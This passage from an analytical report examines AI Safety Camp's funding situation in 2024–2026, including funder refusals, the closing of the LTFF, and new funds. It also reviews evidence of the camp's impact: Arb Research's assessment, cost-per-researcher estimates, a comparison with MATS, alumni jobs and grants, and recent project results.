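Some refusals may have had little to do with the camp. After the SFF gave the camp nothing in its main 2024 round, the organisers received one comment from someone who called themselves "a big believer in this project". They also got a general explanation that about 100 projects had applied and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community around LessWrong. Linsefors pointed out that Habryka's own organisation was also short of money, and said she hadn't seen its work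 get worse.

Donors who don't know this can easily read too much into a refusal. Kwa thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason to turn the camp down, and asked if anyone had written the case against it. Austin Chen of Manifund held back from giving more partly because he couldn't understand why others weren't keener. Another donor, Jason, was also puzzled, but pledged anyway because the camp would get his money only if others offered about thirty times as much.

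Gáspár had met dozens of people at conferences who thought the camp was great, didn't know why it lacked funding, and thought somewhat less of it as a result. He worried that people weren't donating because others weren't donating, and that nobody really knew why.

A simple calculation shows how this can mislead people. Suppose each funder refuses a good programme 40% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. A donor who starts with even odds that the programme is good should lower them to one to two after hearing about one refusal. Three independent refusals would lower the odds to one to eight. But if the second and third funders copied the first, the odds should stay at one to two. And if money is so scarce that funders refuse 80% of good programmes too, a refusal gives the donor no evidence about whether the programme is good.

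Habryka had assessed the camp for both the LTFF and the SFF, so donors should have counted their refusals as less than two independent judgments. A commenter who had also decided against the camp agreed that there were few funders, and gave little weight to whether a project could get their money. Bushnaq went further and was inclined to ignore the usual donors. He wrote that they had repeatedly been wrong about the camp, and that people had told the organisers before the first edition that training programmes were unnecessary. Ignoring those donors is reasonable for someone who knows the camp well, but most donors don't and would need another way to judge it.

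### The funders in late 2026

The LTFF is closing, as its head, Caleb Parikh, announced on 11 August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, and that many other funders now supported similar work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, also found some of his favourite kinds of grant legally difficult or risky for its reputation. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

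About $2.8M of the LTFF's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka recently started. The platform uses the same process as the SFF, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. The first round was expected to pay out $15M to $25M, with further rounds about every three months. Habryka, the camp's best-known critic, therefore now runs one of the main platforms where it could seek funding. But he doesn't decide alone, and the camp could still do well if a funder follows an evaluator who likes it.

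The other $0.9M or so will help start the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) describes it as taking applications at any time and usually giving less than $150K. That amount would be enough for a full edition of the camp without stipends. The fund supports field-building, but Lowe Lundin, who runs it, thinks the field already has many programmes for developing people and too few organisations, so the camp would probably do better to apply as an incubator than as a source of new talent. However, the fund is for new projects, and a twelfth edition may not count as one.

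Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Even a tiny share of that would pay for the camp many times over. But the money would come from people who got rich from the companies Ellen wants to stop, and he has said he won't change the camp's research to please a funder.

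## What the evidence shows about the camp's results

Donors who didn't want to rely on other funders' refusals had one formal study to consult. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, a small consultancy, which published it in January 2024 as *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin. Sam Holton, who did the analysis, had expected nearly everyone at the camp to be heading into AI safety anyway. He was surprised by how many people seemed to have entered the field because of the camp.

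### Counting new researchers

Holton tried to estimate how many participants become AI safety researchers who wouldn't have entered the field without the camp. He thought this was the camp's main effect, because a few months of part-time work probably can't change how hard or how well someone works for the rest of a career.

Arb surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. Holton chose those three editions because they were all online and took place long enough ago for participants to have published since.

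Twenty-one of the 101 people (20.8%) had published nothing on AI before the camp but published at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project and its follow-ups. Some of them already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they might well have published without the camp. Holton excluded those with such experience, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who plausibly changed course. He gives Fabien Roger, who went on to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a typical example.

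In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about the camp were more likely to answer, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. But that seems inconsistent with the career data, since the 8 people from three editions would already make up 3.2% of the 249.

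Holton trusted the 7.9% estimate most. He was 70% confident that future camps would convert 5–10% of participants. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, and it doesn't account for doubt about whether the camp changed those eight careers.

Counting publications is also a rough measure, because it includes a first paper on ordinary machine learning but leaves out a policy job without publications. Lucius Bushnaq's research at Apollo grew out of his AISC6 project, so the count could have missed him, even though Arb thought he was probably the most impactful of the people who called the camp pivotal.

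A comparison group would have helped more than a better measure. The camp was getting over 200 applications a year, so Arb could have checked how many people who narrowly missed a place entered the field anyway. Many of them might have done so. Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), which the camp did not commission. He found that most participants had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment and were using the camp to test whether research suited them and to have something to show employers.

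### The price of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin calculated the cost per new researcher by dividing the camp's yearly budget by the number of people it turns into researchers, assuming 100 participants a year. The first two rows below are their estimates, and the last uses the lowest survey rate.

| Share converted | $60K a year | $300K a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6K | $30K |
| 5% | $12K | $60K |
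| 1.6% | $37K | $187K |

In the January 2024 appeal, AI Safety Camp told donors that it created one new researcher for about $12K to $30K. Those are the middle two of Arb's four estimates, which run from $6K to $60K. Arb also used the $12K to $30K range in its summary, so the organisers quoted it fairly. But the middle estimates pair the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one, as if a better-funded camp would convert twice as many people. Holton gave no evidence for this, though it may be true.

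Actual spending has fit the range fairly well. AISC10 cost $189K. If it had about as many team members as AISC9, which had 130, the cost per person converted would be $15K to $29K at a conversion rate of 5–10%, and about $90K at 1.6%.

For comparison, Holton estimated that the LTFF was paying $53K a year for people to learn AI safety research and $80K a year for each working researcher. He tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher was slightly better value than funding a typical project. But the value depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a university or company does, the donor gets years of research for the price of the camp. If the same few funders do, each new researcher adds about $80K a year to their costs. Holton thought funders short of money might do better to support established researchers.

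### Who did the study, and which camps it covered

The organisers paid Arb $10K for the assessment, using separate funding. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp. Holton worked independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Without him, the share who did so would fall from 16.7% to 13%. The 7.9% figure wouldn't change, because he attended the first camp and Holton tracked only later ones.

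In the LessWrong discussion of the 2024 appeal, one commenter argued that people very rarely make strongly negative public statements about whoever is paying them. An organiser replied that the payment to Arb was a one-off. The commenter thought Arb would still feel indebted and would have future clients to think about. Remmelt Ellen said he had wanted neutral research but agreed that readers should treat the report with some scepticism.

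Bias could do the most damage at the step from 21 people to 8, which depended on Holton's judgement. But one wouldn't expect someone trying to please a client to remove that many people.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, commented that the camps had been too different from one another to evaluate together. Holton replied that this was why he preferred the figures from the three online editions. But all three came before the research-lead format, and Oliver Habryka thought the projects had become much weaker since then. The three may not have been typical even of the older camps, because Ellen ranks AISC4 among the worst and AISC6 had unusually many established mentors.

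Steiner's interviews give some reason to think the new format hasn't hurt. Participants told him mentors added surprisingly little unless they put in a lot of time, which most didn't. A research lead who works with the team every week might be more useful to a beginner than a famous mentor who occasionally reads a draft.

Holton wanted to repeat the analysis on AISC8. Linda Linsefors said Arb would interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, for a second report. That report doesn't seem to have come out, and neither of the camp's later fundraising pages on Manifund mentions it.

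### Speed and the comparison with MATS

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to counting only people who entered the field because of the camp. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's post, he wrote that MATS gets much of its impact from people who might have entered the field anyway but would have taken much longer to become good researchers. He thought the field mainly lacked training and mentorship, so it made little sense to compare the cost of producing a researcher with the cost of employing one for a year. Funders can't employ researchers whom nobody has trained, he argued. He added that several MATS alumni credited AISC with helping them learn to lead research, which Holton hadn't counted.

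Linsefors agreed that this described MATS but didn't think the camp was one stage of a pipeline. People join it at many points in their careers, and one person who had led a project one year joined another lead's team the next.

Many people attend both AISC and MATS, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Jacques Thibodeau left his job, worked on an AISC project for four months, attended two rounds of MATS and then got a grant for independent research. If both programmes count him as a success, donors will fund each of them for the same result.

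Comparing the alumni of MATS and AI Safety Camp would mostly show how selective the programmes are, because a programme that turns away most applicants would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. Kidd said MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, and Leech remembered a figure nearer 3% for 2023, compared with 80% at the first AI Safety Camp.

Cost is easier to compare. Linsefors guesses that MATS costs about $50K per participant, so even if every participant became a new researcher, MATS would spend $50K on each. At $3K per participant, the top of the camp's range, the camp would match that if only 6% of its participants became new researchers. But this comparison doesn't count speeding people up or producing better researchers, which is what MATS is trying to do.

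A commenter suggested a way to measure all of these effects together. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, had built a model that rates training programmes by the quality-adjusted research years they produce. Holton tried it on the camp. He assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of work and cost $30K, which gives

10 years ÷ $30K ≈ 333 years per $1M

This was close to the Center's estimate for its own course for machine learning students. Joel Becker, another commenter, pointed out two mistakes. The model counts a research engineer as only a tenth of a research scientist. It also discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years of work done now. Holton recalculated. Ten years of discounted work come to about 4.5, and he assumed that half of the new researchers would be scientists and ignored the rest:

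333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 years per $1M

He added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve this again. The result also depends heavily on the cost of $30K per researcher. It would be about 190 years per $1M at $12K and about 12 at $187K.

None of these figures include people who would have entered the field later without the camp. Suppose that 100 participants include five converts and ten people who start a year early. With Holton's discount, the converts add 22.5 years of research and the early starters add about 10. If these numbers are roughly right, Arb's method misses a substantial part of the benefit.

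### Few papers

Thomas Kwa, the alignment researcher who questioned Ellen's judgement, also asked in a comment on AI Safety Camp's 2024 appeal what the camp had produced recently. He noted that all but two of the papers on its Manifund page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop. He thought this was a poor result for an edition with 52 participants. He also argued that a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, so Arb should have estimated the value of alumni's research instead of counting people.

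Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers, six from the camp's first four years and two from the next two, so the rate had barely dropped. He argued that if the early camps were good, as Kwa had heard from colleagues, the number of papers couldn't be a reliable sign of quality.

Linsefors said that most of the camp's value comes from what people learn, and that the list left out what alumni published later. Her example was Marius Hobbhahn, an AISC6 participant who later co-founded Apollo Research. She agreed that a few people matter most, but was less sure how many of the camp's most successful alumni would have succeeded without it.

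Her answer explains the short list, but it also makes the camp more difficult to judge, because learning is hard to observe and takes years to produce results. The people Steiner interviewed mostly valued what they had learned about themselves, which supports her answer.

Kwa looked at one AISC8 project in a field he knew, on ways to stop an AI system from pursuing a flawed goal too hard. He thought it fell slightly short of one of his own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks, and guessed that the team had spent at least 24. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said that they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject.

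### Jobs, organisations and grants

On its January 2025 fundraising page, AI Safety Camp claimed that alumni had gone on to 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that camp projects had received $1.4 million in grants.

The itemised list of positions shows 29 jobs. Adding the 16 founders makes 45, and adding the interns, scholars and one contractor instead makes 41, so it isn't clear how the organisers got 43, though both totals are close. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) gives 159 participants for that edition, which brings the total for the first nine to about 410. The 45 jobs and founders are about 11% of that, slightly above the 5–10% that Holton expected the camp to convert. But the list includes people who would have found work in the field anyway.

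The organisers' list is also incomplete. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's funding case, Ellen discovered that he had missed two of the four alumni working at Apollo and a $125K grant to Bushnaq's team. The organisers can list only what they hear about, and they may hear less from people who drifted away.

The list contains ten organisations with alumni as founders, but the organisers named only three that began in conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. They also considered jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and were seriously worried about jobs at other companies building advanced AI, though only a handful of the entries are jobs of either kind.

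The grants add up to $1.378 million.

| Project | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for high-risk AI (AISC8) | $594K | 43% |
| Ellen's research on whether AI can be controlled (AISC7) | $305K | 22% |
| Modelling Cooperation (AISC3) | $240K | 17% |
| Eight other projects | $239K | 17% |

The first nine editions had 100 teams, so about one in nine received a grant, and three of those teams got more than four fifths of the money. This fits the organisers' incubator argument, but with so few large successes, the total is almost no help in predicting what the next edition will produce. Without the policy project and Ellen's own research, the total would be $479K over seven years.

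The $1.4 million in grants from several funders is useful evidence of the projects' quality, especially when those funders had turned down the camp itself. But a donor can't count it as a return on the camp's budget, because grants are also a cost to the field and the results depend on what the teams did with the money.

### What alumni say

Nearly all the alumni who commented on the fundraising page were enthusiastic, but those who got nothing from the camp had little reason to visit a page asking for money. The proportion of praise therefore doesn't show how many alumni benefited, and the details in the comments are more useful.

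Several people estimated how much time the camp had saved them. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab thought that without it he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Bushnaq said the same of himself and thought he might not have entered the field at all. JJ Hepburn's estimate was 18 months. All three mainly described the benefit Kidd was talking about, which was entering the field sooner.

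Marcel Mir's account is easier to check. He joined AISC9 after a master's degree in law, and it was his first chance to work on AI governance. His team designed a way for AI companies to document the copyrighted material in their training data, and submitted it to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. By early 2025 he was about to start a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and he returned to lead a project in AISC10. He might have entered the field without the camp, but his case shows that the research-lead format can launch a career. It is too recent for Arb to have counted.

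### Results from AISC10 and AISC11

AI Safety Camp's round-up of AISC10 gives a better idea of what the current format produces. Alice Rigg's team studied whether language models plan ahead, by choosing a later word and then writing towards it, or improvise one word at a time. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on programming problems. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reported that the model often improvised on tasks where earlier researchers had found planning in other models. Training it to follow instructions narrowed and refined the planning it already did.

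Benjamin Kolb's team worked on the same problem as the AISC8 project that Kwa reviewed. They tested quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better options that a trusted policy might choose, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Quantilization did better than the usual method, which penalises a system for straying from the trusted policy. The team found only two suitable test settings, but even a small experiment was worth doing because researchers had discussed quantilization much more than they had tried it.

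A team led by Sonakshi Chauhan found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks in several layers, while a DeepSeek model does so in one layer and Gemma in none. The team submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

These findings from part-time teams are modest but real, similar in kind to those of a master's project. Other teams had less to show. A group of 23 reported preliminary results on how models process numerical data. The Stop AI team handed out flyers in San Francisco for three months and said they had talked to thousands of people, but gave no evidence that anyone had changed their mind. The organisers reported that some participants had moved into full-time AI safety work, but didn't say how many.

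The camp doesn't seem to have published a similar round-up for AISC11, which ended in April 2026. One participant, Erik Leklem, wrote on Ellen's AISC12 fundraising page that the camp had been a big part of his decision to leave a national security career in the US government and work on AI safety full-time. He was still in the middle of his project at the time.
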